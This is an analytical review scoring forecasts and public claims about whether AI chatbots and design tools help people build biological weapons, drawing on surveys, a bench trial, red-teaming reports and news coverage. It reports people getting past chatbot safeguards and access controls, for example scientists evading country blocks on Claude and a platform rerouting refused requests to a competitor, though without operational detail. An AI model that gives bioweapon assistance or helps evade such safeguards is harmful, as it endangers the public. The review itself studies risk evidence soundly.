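The critics' arguments mostly work as reassurances, so the same scale applies to them.

| Claim | Rating | Confidence and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Critics: written instructions cannot convey hands-on laboratory skill | Held up in part | Low. Participants preferred video to any AI model, and few completed the core tasks. But most of them learned cell culture without a mentor, and no trial has separated text from video. |
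| Critics: novices cannot judge AI advice well enough to gain much from it | Held up | Moderate, and only for the models of mid-2025. Many AI users acted on a faulty cloning plan, and the trial found no significant gain on its main measure. |
| Critics: teamwork and organization are the main obstacle | Cannot be tested | Moderate. The historical cases fit the claim, but no trial has studied teams at the bench. |
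| Brent and McKelvey: models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons | Cannot be tested | Moderate. The models gave accurate answers, but nobody followed them at the bench, and the claim gives no success rate. |
| Active Site: AI had no large effect on novices as of mid-2025 | Held up | Moderate. The confidence interval excludes a gain of ten percentage points, but this is one trial and it could have missed a doubling. |
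| Lentzos and colleagues: AI as of 2024 is unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons "in the next few years" | Not yet due | High. The claim dates from September 2024. |
| Rodriguez and colleagues: trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift | Cannot be tested | High. "Could" is compatible with any result. |

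## Forecasts that carried a date or a probability

Many of the claims scored so far could not be tested because they gave no date, number or measure. A few forecasts were specific enough to test. The Forecasting Research Institute collected most of these in two surveys, one about AI and epidemics and the other about the result of Active Site's laboratory trial. Two more came from AI companies, and they qualify for scoring because the companies had consulted outside biosecurity specialists. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the US Senate in July 2023 what AI might be able to do within two to three years, and OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it expected its upcoming models to reach a danger level it had already defined.

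### A virology milestone years ahead of schedule

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. Respondents estimated the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028, then re-estimated it under 13 scenarios about what AI could do. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT by early 2026.

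The median respondent didn't expect AI to match the team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. By then, AI had probably also achieved a second of the 13 capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

The date of the match is somewhat uncertain. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a May 2026 feature, reports that the latest models score 55 to 61 percent on the VCT, which it describes as level with teams of top virologists. The best model had scored 43.8 percent in April 2025. Even if the match came only in 2026, the median forecast was more than four years too late.

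Part of the error may have come from misjudging virologists rather than AI. The Forecasting Research Institute arranged for teams of virologists to take the test only after it had seen the forecasts, so respondents had to guess how well a top team would do. Individual virologists averaged 22.1 percent, lower than many people would expect of experts. A respondent who overestimated the team's score would have assumed AI had to match a higher score than it really did.

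### Predicting the laboratory trial

For the second survey, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks in Active Site's trial. The table gives the errors from both surveys. A positive error in the first row means that AI improved sooner than forecasters expected. In the other rows, it means that novices did worse, or AI helped them less, than forecast. We calculated the gains by subtracting one group median from the other, so they are approximate.

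| Quantity | Forecasters | Forecast | Result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date AI matches the top virology team | All 68 in the first survey | After 2030 | By April 2025 | More than +5 years |
| Success with internet only | All 77 in the second survey | 12% | 6.6% | +5.4 points |
| | Superforecasters | 8.2% | 6.6% | +1.6 points |
| | Virologists | 30% | 6.6% | +23.4 points |
| Success with AI and internet | All 77 | 27% | 5.2% | +21.8 points |
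| | Superforecasters | 16.2% | 5.2% | +11.0 points |
| | Virologists | 40% | 5.2% | +34.8 points |
| Gain from AI | All 77 | +15 points | −1.4 points | +16.4 points |
| | Superforecasters | +8 points | −1.4 points | +9.4 points |
| | Virologists | +10 points | −1.4 points | +11.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

Only five people succeeded without AI and four with it, so chance could have moved the results by several points. By our calculation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 3 to 14 percent with the internet only and about 2 to 13 percent with AI. The overall forecast of 12 percent for the internet group falls within its interval. For the AI group, the overall forecast of 27 percent is far above the interval, and the superforecasters' 16 percent is also above it. As a group, the forecasters predicted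 reasonably well how novices would do without AI but overestimated how much AI would help.

The virologists made a different mistake, which was mainly to think the laboratory work much easier for beginners than it is. Their forecast for novices without AI was 30 percent, more than four times the actual rate. They expected AI to raise it to 40 percent, an increase of a third. Hong and colleagues' best estimate from pooling all the tasks was also an increase of about a third, with a wide margin of error. The virologists therefore came closest of any group on the relative increase, although their forecasts were the least accurate in percentage points.

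The comparison between groups is weak evidence. None of the differences Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The closest was the virologists' higher forecast for the AI group (p = 0.065). When the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers, superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts and virologists the highest in more than 75 percent of the samples. The researchers call this ordering robust, but nearly a quarter of the samples may have given a different one.

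### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

In one survey, experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test. In another, experts overestimated how well novices using AI would do in the lab. The two surveys had different panels, so we can't say that the same people made both mistakes.

One explanation for the overestimate is that forecasters treated test scores as a guide to practical help. AI had already outscored virologists by the time of the second survey, so people had reason to expect a large effect in the laboratory. Trial co-author Joe Torres told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice may spend a week on an answer that a virologist taking a test can discard.

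Another reason, which has little to do with AI, is that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments generally, according to research cited by Hong and colleagues. The trial's designers made the same error even after consulting experts and running pilots. Their planning figure for the AI group was 35 points too high.

Experts may also overestimate how well people perform. They seem to have expected top virologists to score higher on the VCT than they did, and the virologists certainly expected beginners to do better in the laboratory. This tendency would explain the errors in both directions, though neither survey tested this directly.

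Forecasters have also underestimated AI on tests that don't involve a comparison with virologists, so that comparison can't be the whole explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the first 38 questions to be settled from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The questions included AI's scores on three benchmarks and the date of its first gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025. On average, experts in the field gave the actual outcomes of these AI questions a probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent.

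Superforecasters did worse than experts on the tournament's AI questions and better on the laboratory trial. They expected less change than the experts in both cases, so which group did better depended on how much change occurred. A rule that predicted no change beat most individuals in the tournament. The trial result is therefore a poor reason to prefer superforecasters on the next question about AI and biology. An official would do better to ask whether the forecast concerns a model's score or a person's success with the model, since forecasts were too low for the first and too high for the second.

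### What happened to the risk estimates

The first survey's two risk figures are easy to misuse now that AI has matched the virologists. Suppose one person held both. If p is the probability that AI matches the team by early 2026, and r is the risk of an epidemic if it does not, then:

0.3% = (p × 1.5%) + ((1 − p) × r)

The risk r cannot be negative, so p is at most 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20 percent. If p were 10 percent, r would be about 0.17 percent. The respondents' 0.3 percent estimate therefore reflected a belief that the early match that later occurred was unlikely, which fits their expectation that a match would come after 2030. Group medians need not obey this formula exactly, but the conclusion still holds.

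The second survey gives a reason for caution about replacing it with 1.5 percent. Active Site first approached the institute in August 2025, so the second panel answered after the match. The panel's median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 percent. Respondents gave that forecast before they knew the trial's result, so the result cannot have reassured them.

The panels were different, and some respondents may not have known about the match. Others may have counted on safeguards, which AI companies strengthened during 2025. A high score on the VCT also probably looked less alarming once a model had achieved it and no disaster had followed. The first survey's results seemed to imply multiplying the risk by five in April 2025, but a similar panel gave the old figure later that year or soon after. Such conditional forecasts are better evidence of what worries experts than of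 how they will react when it happens.

The median forecast of the 65 people who answered both rounds fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they saw the trial's result. More of them lowered their forecasts than raised them, so the direction of the change is fairly clear, but its size is not. Parry and colleagues give the original median for all 77 respondents as 0.3 percent in their main text, but a footnote implies it was 0.2. Respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by the second round, which could have brought their answers closer together regardless of the trial. The fall of 0.1 percentage points is also small compared with the spread of first-round answers, the middle half of which ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

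The second panel did treat laboratory skill as relevant to the risk. Its median respondent put the risk at 1.3 percent if half the participants in a hypothetical trial completed the core tasks, and at 0.3 percent if only 5 percent did. The estimated risk rose about fourfold for a tenfold rise in success, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles that laboratory skill doesn't remove.

The 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a lower risk than the whole panel, at 0.18 percent before the result and 0.10 percent after it. Their accuracy on the trial may not make their risk estimates more reliable, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation in its 2022 tournament between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Experts and superforecasters disagreed in that tournament too. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*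 reports that biorisk experts put more than twice the probability that superforecasters did on a pathogen killing over 1 percent of the population in a five-year period. Only seven such experts finished the tournament, compared with 73 superforecasters, so the result is a poor measure of what the field believes.

### Two forecasts from AI developers

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a Senate subcommittee about six months of research with unnamed biosecurity experts. They had studied whether AI could supply the specialized knowledge needed for the harder steps of making a biological weapon, which people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. He reported that the models of 2023 could do so for some steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from that progress, he saw "a substantial risk" that, without suitable safeguards, AI would "fill in all the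 missing pieces" within two to three years, which meant between July 2025 and July 2026.

The Washington Times (2023) reported the substantial risk and the timeframe of two to three years, but its sentence on the forecast left out the condition about safeguards.

OpenAI's forecast defined the predicted capability more precisely but was vaguer about the date. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 18, 2025), OpenAI said it expected "upcoming" models to reach the level it calls High, at which a model could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats. It judged that o3 was still below that level. The company had consulted specialists in biosecurity and bioterrorism about its tests, and admitted that the tests rested on assumptions that were hard to check. Executives repeated the forecast to reporters,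 and Axios used the more urgent word "imminent" in its headline, *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

Whether either forecast came true depends on what counts as fulfillment.

| Possible test | Amodei: "all the missing pieces" by July 2026 | OpenAI: coming models reach High |
|---|---|---|
| AI outscores specialists on written questions | Met by April 2025 | Met, but the definition asks for more |
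| Developers can no longer rule out serious help to novices | Met in 2025 | Met in 2025 |
| People with AI write a complete, workable plan | Not met in Anthropic's published trials | Not met in the same trials |
| Novices with AI do significantly better at the bench | Not met with mid-2025 models | Not met, though the trial barely covered OpenAI's next model |

Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. But when OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

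Acting before the evidence is definitive makes sense when the possible harm is that large, but the same standard is a bad way to score a forecast, because a company can fail to rule out a danger simply by having weak tests. OpenAI also had the unusual role of both making the prediction and deciding whether it had come true. The forecast was right within months if the decision to add safeguards counts as fulfillment, but nobody has shown that the models gave novices the help described in the definition.

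The laboratory trial doesn't prove OpenAI's forecast wrong either. Participants received GPT-5 on August 7 and finished on August 22, so most of their work relied on older models. Many of them may also have had less training than OpenAI assumed in its definition. OpenAI wrote "upcoming" without giving an end date, so a later model could still fulfill the forecast.

Amodei's forecast can be judged more firmly. By December 2025, according to Hindustan Times, the UK AI Security Institute had found that major models could reliably write scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, far more than the models of 2023 could do. But he said "all" the missing pieces, and Anthropic's own trials, some with safeguards removed, still showed gaps in 2026.

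Amodei predicted only a substantial risk, which can exist without coming true, so his forecast is hard to score. If he had given a probability, such as 30 percent, someone could at least have grouped the forecast with others and checked how often they came true.

### Forecasts still open

Several forecasts have not reached their dates or met their conditions.

| Forecast | Due | What would settle it |
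|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues' panel: 7% of novices with AI complete the core tasks | A repeat of the trial in 2026 | A repeat with current models |
| The same panel: 11% do so | A repeat in 2030 | A repeat with the models of 2030 |
| The same panel: 0.2% chance of a large human-caused outbreak | End of 2028 | A single year cannot settle it |
| Righetti: about a 1% annual risk of an epidemic from an attack by a lone actor or very small group | After AI passes two tests | AI would first have to add ten percentage points to science graduates' success at making a virus and help produce attack plans that experts rate satisfactory |

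The 7 percent forecast is the next one that anyone could check. It was the median after respondents had learned the 2025 result, and the middle half of the answers fell between 6 and 7.5 percent. That narrow range shows that respondents largely agreed, but it is weak evidence of how sure each of them was.

A repeat of the same size would be a weak test of this forecast. With 77 people in the AI group, 7 percent is about five successes and 11 percent is about eight. If the true rate were 7 percent, chance alone would produce eight or more successes about one time in six. By our calculation, a 95 percent confidence interval would lie entirely above 7 percent only with about ten successes or more. A repeat would therefore need more people, or an agreement beforehand to count intermediate steps as well.

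The 7 percent forecast may be too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that ruined participants' cloning plans. However, the panel's earlier forecast was too high, and better advice won't help someone who then fails at the lab work. If nobody runs the trial in 2026, the forecast can't be tested.

### Verdicts

| Claim | Rating | Confidence and reason |
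|---|---|---|
| First survey: AI will not match a top virology team on the VCT until after 2030 | Did not hold up | High. o3 matched the team by April 2025, and later models have scored higher still. |
| First survey: the 2028 epidemic risk is 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches the team by early 2026 | Not yet due | High. AI has met the condition, but the year in question is 2028, and one year's outcome will reveal little about so small a risk. |
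| Second survey: 27% of novices succeed with AI, compared with 12% without it | Did not hold up | Moderate. The forecast for the AI group was far outside the margin of error, but there has been only one trial. |
| Amodei: a substantial risk that AI fills in all the missing pieces within two to three years, without safeguards | Held up in part | Low. AI supplied many of the pieces by the deadline, but expert graders still found serious gaps, and "substantial risk" has no agreed meaning. |
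| OpenAI: upcoming models will reach High capability in biology | Cannot be tested | Moderate. OpenAI added safeguards as a precaution, but the forecast has no deadline and no published trial matches the definition. |
| Second survey: 7% of novices with AI succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat | Not yet due | High. Nobody appears to have published a repeat. |

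## Public claims and the evidence released for them

Many widely reported claims about AI and biological weapons are harder to check than forecasts because they describe something a chatbot has already done, usually in private. Outsiders can test such a claim only if the people who made it release their evidence. Some have published full results, while others have offered little more than an anecdote.

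Five questions help in comparing a headline with the evidence behind it:

- What exactly did the source claim?
- What did anyone measure, and what did they compare it with?
- How much of the evidence have they published?
- How long after the event did they publish it?
- What are they still withholding, and why?

*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, July 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation whose sources included current and former employees of AI companies. "Hundreds" refers to the users who asked, although the full headline ends "and It Answered", which suggests that ChatGPT gave hundreds of people what they wanted. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users received step-by-step guides, which employees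 thought high school biology students could follow, but it doesn't say how many users received them.

The two articles also date the questions differently, with Pearl placing them in the summer of 2025 and The Decoder dating them from that summer onward. In both accounts, the public learned of the earliest questions about a year later. The story is good evidence that people ask chatbots such questions, but weak evidence of how much more the chatbots helped than a search engine would have.

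### Gryphon's red-teaming and the test tubes

Gryphon Scientific's work for Anthropic led to public warnings well before public results. Anthropic's July 2023 post *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* described using specialists to probe models for dangerous knowledge. That November, Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* quoted Casagrande as saying that the models were developing "extremely, extremely fast". He said he was concerned by what his biologists had found when they tested Claude and other models.

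Casagrande's statement to the Senate forum a few weeks later explained how his team had asked its questions, but it discussed the leading models as a group, so readers can't tell which findings came from Claude. Anthropic's 2024 result for Claude 3, from a test that also involved Gryphon, was not much clearer. Peppin and colleagues list the testers' expertise as unspecified and the statistical significance as unclear. Outsiders knew that the specialists were worried and roughly how they had worked, but had to trust them about the size of the effect.

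The best-known claim from this period came from a White House briefing in the spring of 2023. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that Casagrande brought a small black box of a dozen test tubes holding ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had given him the recipe. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024) quotes more of the article, including his warning that tools like ChatGPT could help terrorists identify dangerous agents and secure the materials.

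The story became public more than a year after the briefing. In February 2026 a RAND commentary repeated, "according to Casagrande", that the chatbot had given him the recipe, and added that it had offered ideas about targets. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of an April 2026 New York Times investigation, gives a different account. It reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, asked ChatGPT for help and filled the test tubes, and that a colleague took them to the White House.

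The two accounts may describe a joint project, but it matters who asked the questions, because a genetic engineer can spot a chatbot's mistakes. The demonstration showed officials that a chatbot could give an expert accurate instructions, but nobody assembled the ingredients. It also included no comparison with the internet, so officials could not tell from it how much the chatbot had added.

The RAND commentary says that Casagrande's prop showed officials "how rapidly AI had collapsed the barriers" to engineering such weapons. This claim goes further than both the results of RAND's trial and Casagrande's own statement to the Senate forum, which acknowledged that the models made many errors.

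### The transcripts of April 2026

For the New York Times investigation, scientists shared more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots described how to obtain genetic material, turn it into a weapon and release it. The article leaves out the details that seemed most likely to help an attacker.

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested a chatbot for its developer in the summer of 2025. He says that it explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and described a plan for releasing it. His account is hard to check because a confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the product. The company added some safeguards after his tests. He considers them insufficient, but outsiders cannot test them without knowing which chatbot he used.

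The other transcripts are stronger evidence because the Times showed them to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a specialist in biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced attackers often have more trouble turning a virus into a weapon than producing the virus. Kuhn's claim concerns expert uplift, which no published bench trial has measured.

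Selected transcripts can't show how often chatbots give dangerous answers. A scientist with 15 alarming conversations to share might have asked about 1,500 questions of a model that gives a dangerous answer 1 percent of the time, or 15 questions of a model that gives one every time.

Accuracy is another difficulty. An anonymous scientist asked Google's Deep Research for a protocol for a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words. He said the answer was not entirely accurate but could still have helped someone significantly. That may be true for a biologist who can correct the errors, but it is less certain for a novice.

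Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the conversations were not detailed enough to let someone cause harm. Google also said that its newest models would refuse the "more serious" requests, although The Star cites a report that Google's latest model was worse than its leading rivals at refusing high-risk biological questions. Esvelt said that a biologist could easily adapt a toxin suggested by Claude for use against people, and Anthropic disagreed. Testing Esvelt's claim directly would mean making the toxin, so outsiders can only compare expert opinions.

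Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article discloses. The article also says that most experts consider a major catastrophe unlikely, and that users would need some practical expertise to follow a chatbot's instructions. To support the transcripts, it cites published research, including the test on which a model outscored 94 percent of virologists and a study of software that screens DNA orders. Neither measures whether a conversation with a chatbot makes an attack easier, which is what the transcripts are supposed to show.

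In one case in the article, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician and accused him of trying to extract ricin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, based on public reports, he had looked for information already available online. If the investigator is right, a suspected terrorist used a chatbot to prepare, but the case doesn't show that the chatbot improved his chances of success.

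### Anthropic's disclosure of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, released on September 10, 2026, contains evidence of a kind that only an AI company can collect. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. All of the scientists had bypassed controls that block users in certain countries from accessing Claude.

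| Research | What Anthropic says happened |
|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, at a military institute | Claude's safeguards blocked the grant application. The platform that sent it regained access within days of a ban, and Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs. |
| Adapting avian influenza to mammals | A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Anthropic's weaker models, which gave limited help with planning and data analysis. |
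| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity, at a state-linked laboratory | Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. |
| Designing molecules based on venoms, with state support | The work had a stated medical purpose and went ahead largely unimpeded. |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research program | The work went ahead largely unimpeded, and Claude helped write progress reports. |

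News coverage often made the cases sound more definite than Anthropic's own account did. The headline of Volz's New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, suggests that the safeguards stopped the work. They blocked requests outright in only one of the five cases, and even there the research continued. Anthropic banned the accounts when it found them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* goes further, stating that researchers used the models "to develop biological weapons". Anthropic wrote of these scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and said that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat.

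Volz also left a qualifier out of Anthropic's statement about older models. Anthropic said tests had shown that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a *sophisticated* user with dangerous research. Without the word "sophisticated", this appears to contradict Anthropic's statement, when it released Claude Opus 4, that it could no longer rule out meaningful help for people with a basic scientific education. Both statements can be true because they are about different users.

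Anthropic published the cases about four months after finding most of them, a much shorter delay than for the White House story. It withheld technical details and the names of the scientists, institutions and countries. It explained, reasonably, that the people involved are working scientists who could be harmed if named. Without the names and technical details, outsiders can't check whether an institute is military or whether the work was as worrying as Anthropic thought.

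The five cases are also weak evidence of how common such work is, because Anthropic chose its most notable examples. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

Two former officials reviewed the report before publication, according to Volz, though that doesn't mean they checked the conversations behind it. Andrew Weber, of the Council on Strategic Risks, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Anthropic itself didn't go that far. Its head of threat intelligence told Volz that the company didn't know whether the chikungunya work was meant for a weapon. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported concerns about bad actors using AI covertly.

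Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to enikos.gr, a Greek news site summarizing a New York Times article. He credited Anthropic for monitoring its users, provided the company's account was accurate.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how readers interpret the cases. It argues that the safest way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted users, and it describes how one platform, when Claude refused requests, sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. But it admits that banned users returned and that its safeguards let much of the work through. A company gains little by inventing such failures, so these parts of the report deserve more trust than its claim that the safeguards "robustly guard" the subjects they were designed to cover.

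### What AI developers usually publish

Most public evidence about a model's dangerous abilities comes from the report its developer issues at release. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared recent reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* they argue that publishing these reports provides evidence for safety claims and lets other researchers criticize the methods.

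Peppin and colleagues found in December 2024 that the early studies were often speculative or said too little about their methods. They also found that papers on AI safety and papers on biological risk management seldom cited each other. Their conclusion that the danger lay in the future was reasonable at the time but was soon outdated. By the time they presented the paper at a conference in June 2025, Anthropic had reported a much larger gain from Claude Opus 4.

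That month, Epoch AI examined whether developers' tests supported Anthropic's decision to strengthen its safeguards for that model. One of its main findings was that the tests did not fully address the doubts of the people most skeptical about the risk from chatbots. This was fair, since most of those skeptics doubted that written answers would help anyone with laboratory work, and no large laboratory trial had yet appeared.

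Even when a developer publishes a number, readers may not know what it means. *AI and biological risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, repeats Epoch AI's complaint that nobody could tell where Anthropic's fivefold uplift threshold came from. If Anthropic had explained the threshold, readers might have noticed that even a perfect plan could not have reached it.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often get strong results on dangerous tasks, and that the companies then call the models safe without explaining why those results are reassuring. It also says that the companies don't get the best performance out of their models during testing, and don't share enough for outsiders to judge how much the results understate the models' abilities.

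### What to withhold, and who should see it

The best reason to withhold evidence is that it could help an attacker. A transcript that proves a chatbot gave dangerous instructions also contains those instructions. Some of the scientists who spoke to the Times worried that even news coverage could give attackers ideas.

Governments also classify some of the relevant information, which limits what even developers can learn. Transformer quotes a document in which Anthropic says it has "a limited understanding of the threat actors" partly because of such restrictions.

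The case against withholding evidence is that outsiders must then trust people who may benefit from the conclusion. An AI company may want its model to look safe or its rivals to look careless, and a testing firm may want more work. Secrecy also makes honest mistakes harder to find. Rodriguez and colleagues needed access to the participants' chats and notebooks to discover that bad cloning plans explained many of the failures in Active Site's trial.

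Organizations can publish much of what a reader needs to judge their claims without helping an attacker. This includes the number of people in a trial, their training, each group's scores, the margin of error, who funded and graded the work, and how many conversations a scientist held before choosing one to share. Safety concerns can justify withholding a recipe, but they don't explain why Anthropic left out the number of people who tested Claude 3.

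Confidentiality agreements such as Relman's are harder to judge. Naming a chatbot with a serious flaw could lead attackers to it, at least until the company fixes the flaw. But an agreement with no time limit also protects the company from embarrassment after the danger has passed. A fixed delay, or permission for testers to tell a government institute immediately, would reduce the conflict.

Independent reviewers can check dangerous evidence without publishing it. Reed and colleagues point out that several developers already share details of their tests with national AI safety institutes. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. Such a review is most useful when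 the reviewers choose which records to examine and can publish their disagreements. Reviewers who read a finished report, as Weber and Monarez did, can catch overstatements but not cases the report leaves out.

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposes tiers for reporting the results of biological safety tests. Tiered reporting can give specialists more than the public sees, but companies can still hide an embarrassing result if they alone decide what belongs in each tier.

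Managed access to data would let verified researchers study transcripts and scores on a secure system. They could rescore the answers or look for explanations the original team missed. Someone would have to decide who qualifies, though, and in a field this small many of the qualified people have worked for the companies or for one another. Including skeptics such as Peppin and colleagues would make the results more convincing.

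### Verdicts

| Claim | Rating | Confidence and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Casagrande (2023): chatbots could help terrorists identify agents and secure the materials | Cannot be tested | Moderate. "Could" sets no level of help, and the demonstration had no comparison with the internet. |
| Cassidy Nelson of CLTR (2026): chatbots' safeguards are like a flimsy fence that is "easy to overcome" | Held up in part | Moderate. The Times got past ChatGPT's safeguards with a standard method, but Anthropic's confined one researcher to weaker models. |
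| Weber (2026): Anthropic's cases show state-sponsored weapons developers at work | Cannot be tested | High. Anthropic doesn't know what the researchers intended, and outsiders can't identify them. |
| Endy (2026): today's chatbots have had a relatively limited effect on biological risk | Cannot be tested | Moderate. No published bench trial has used models from 2026. |

The next table groups the main claims made since 2023 by the size of the gap between their wording and the public evidence. The gap is small if outsiders can check the claim as worded, moderate if they can check an important part of it, and large if they must take the main point on trust or if the wording goes well beyond the evidence. A large gap doesn't mean the claim is false.

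| Gap | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Active Site: AI had no large effect on novices as of mid-2025 | It registered its plan and published results for every task. |
| Small | Mouton and colleagues: the chatbots of 2023 did not measurably change the risk | They published the scores and explained what the trial could have missed. |
| Small | SecureBio: an AI model outscored 94% of expert virologists | The scores are public, though headlines omit that the model got most questions wrong. |
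| Moderate | OpenAI: GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" | It published the results, but the trial was too small to set a low ceiling. |
| Moderate | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 raised the scores of attack plans 2.5 times | It published the scores but not the detailed grading rules. |
| Moderate | The New York Times: chatbots described how to make and use biological weapons | Seven experts saw the transcripts, but nobody knows how typical they are. |
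| Moderate | Anthropic: state-linked scientists evade its controls to do dual-use research | It described the cases in detail but withheld the names and records. |
| Large | RAND's newsletter: existing models are "not capable of helping" to plan an attack | RAND's own trial could not rule out a modest benefit. |
| Large | Brent and McKelvey: models can already guide users to develop biological weapons | Nobody tested the guidance at the bench. |
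| Large | Gryphon and Anthropic: the abilities of Claude in 2023 were a cause for concern | Readers know roughly how Gryphon tested it, but not how well it did. |
| Large | The White House briefing: a chatbot supplied the recipe for a pandemic | The ingredients remained unassembled, and published accounts differ on who asked. |
| Large | Washington Examiner: researchers used Claude to develop biological weapons | Anthropic does not say that they did. |

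## From chatbots to biological design tools and agents

Most of the claims scored so far concern chatbots, but the best-known demonstration before ChatGPT used drug-design software. Attention moved to chatbots in 2023, and since 2025 more of the warnings have been about biological design tools and the AI agents that could run them. A critic might suspect that the field changes the subject whenever a test goes badly, which readers can check by comparing the dates of the warnings and the tests.

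### Forty thousand molecules, none of them made

A Swiss government laboratory that works on defense against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, to speak at a 2021 conference about how others could misuse its technology. The company's software normally designs molecules that act on a disease and rejects any it predicts to be toxic. For the talk, the company made the software favor toxicity instead. Ekins, the company's chief executive, reproduces the published account in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the company's threshold, including the nerve agent VX and several other known chemical weapons. It predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

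The work was done entirely on a computer, and King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) confirms that nobody made any of the molecules. The software can find real weapons, since its list included VX, but nobody knows how many of the new molecules would be stable, possible to make, or as toxic as predicted. The figure of 40,000 also depends on the threshold and on how long the software ran, so a longer run would have produced a much larger number without any change in the danger.

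Within weeks, von Csefalvay (2022) published a rebuttal, *A different shade of grey*, which called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already had enough chemical weapons. This objection is strong for terrorists, since Aum Shinrikyo's difficulty was in using a nerve agent that chemists had known about for decades. It is weaker for governments, which might want an agent that isn't on any control list.

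Officials took the study seriously. Ekins lists contact with White House staff in March 2022, the month of publication, and a talk in June to the Australia Group, the countries that coordinate export controls on such materials. He has since asked whether anyone should have done the work at all. In September 2026, the study's number was still in the headline of a Japanese article in MIT Technology Review, *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons", 2026).

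### Two kinds of danger

ChatGPT came out eight months after the drug-discovery study, and by mid-2023 most of the public warnings were about chatbots. Jonas Sandbrink, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, argued that people were running two dangers together. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, introduced the term "biological design tool" and set out what each kind of AI might do if nobody added safeguards:

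| | Without chatbots | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | A small number of people can cause large-scale harm | More people can do what those few can do now |
| With design tools | The same few can cause greater harm | More people can cause the greater harm |

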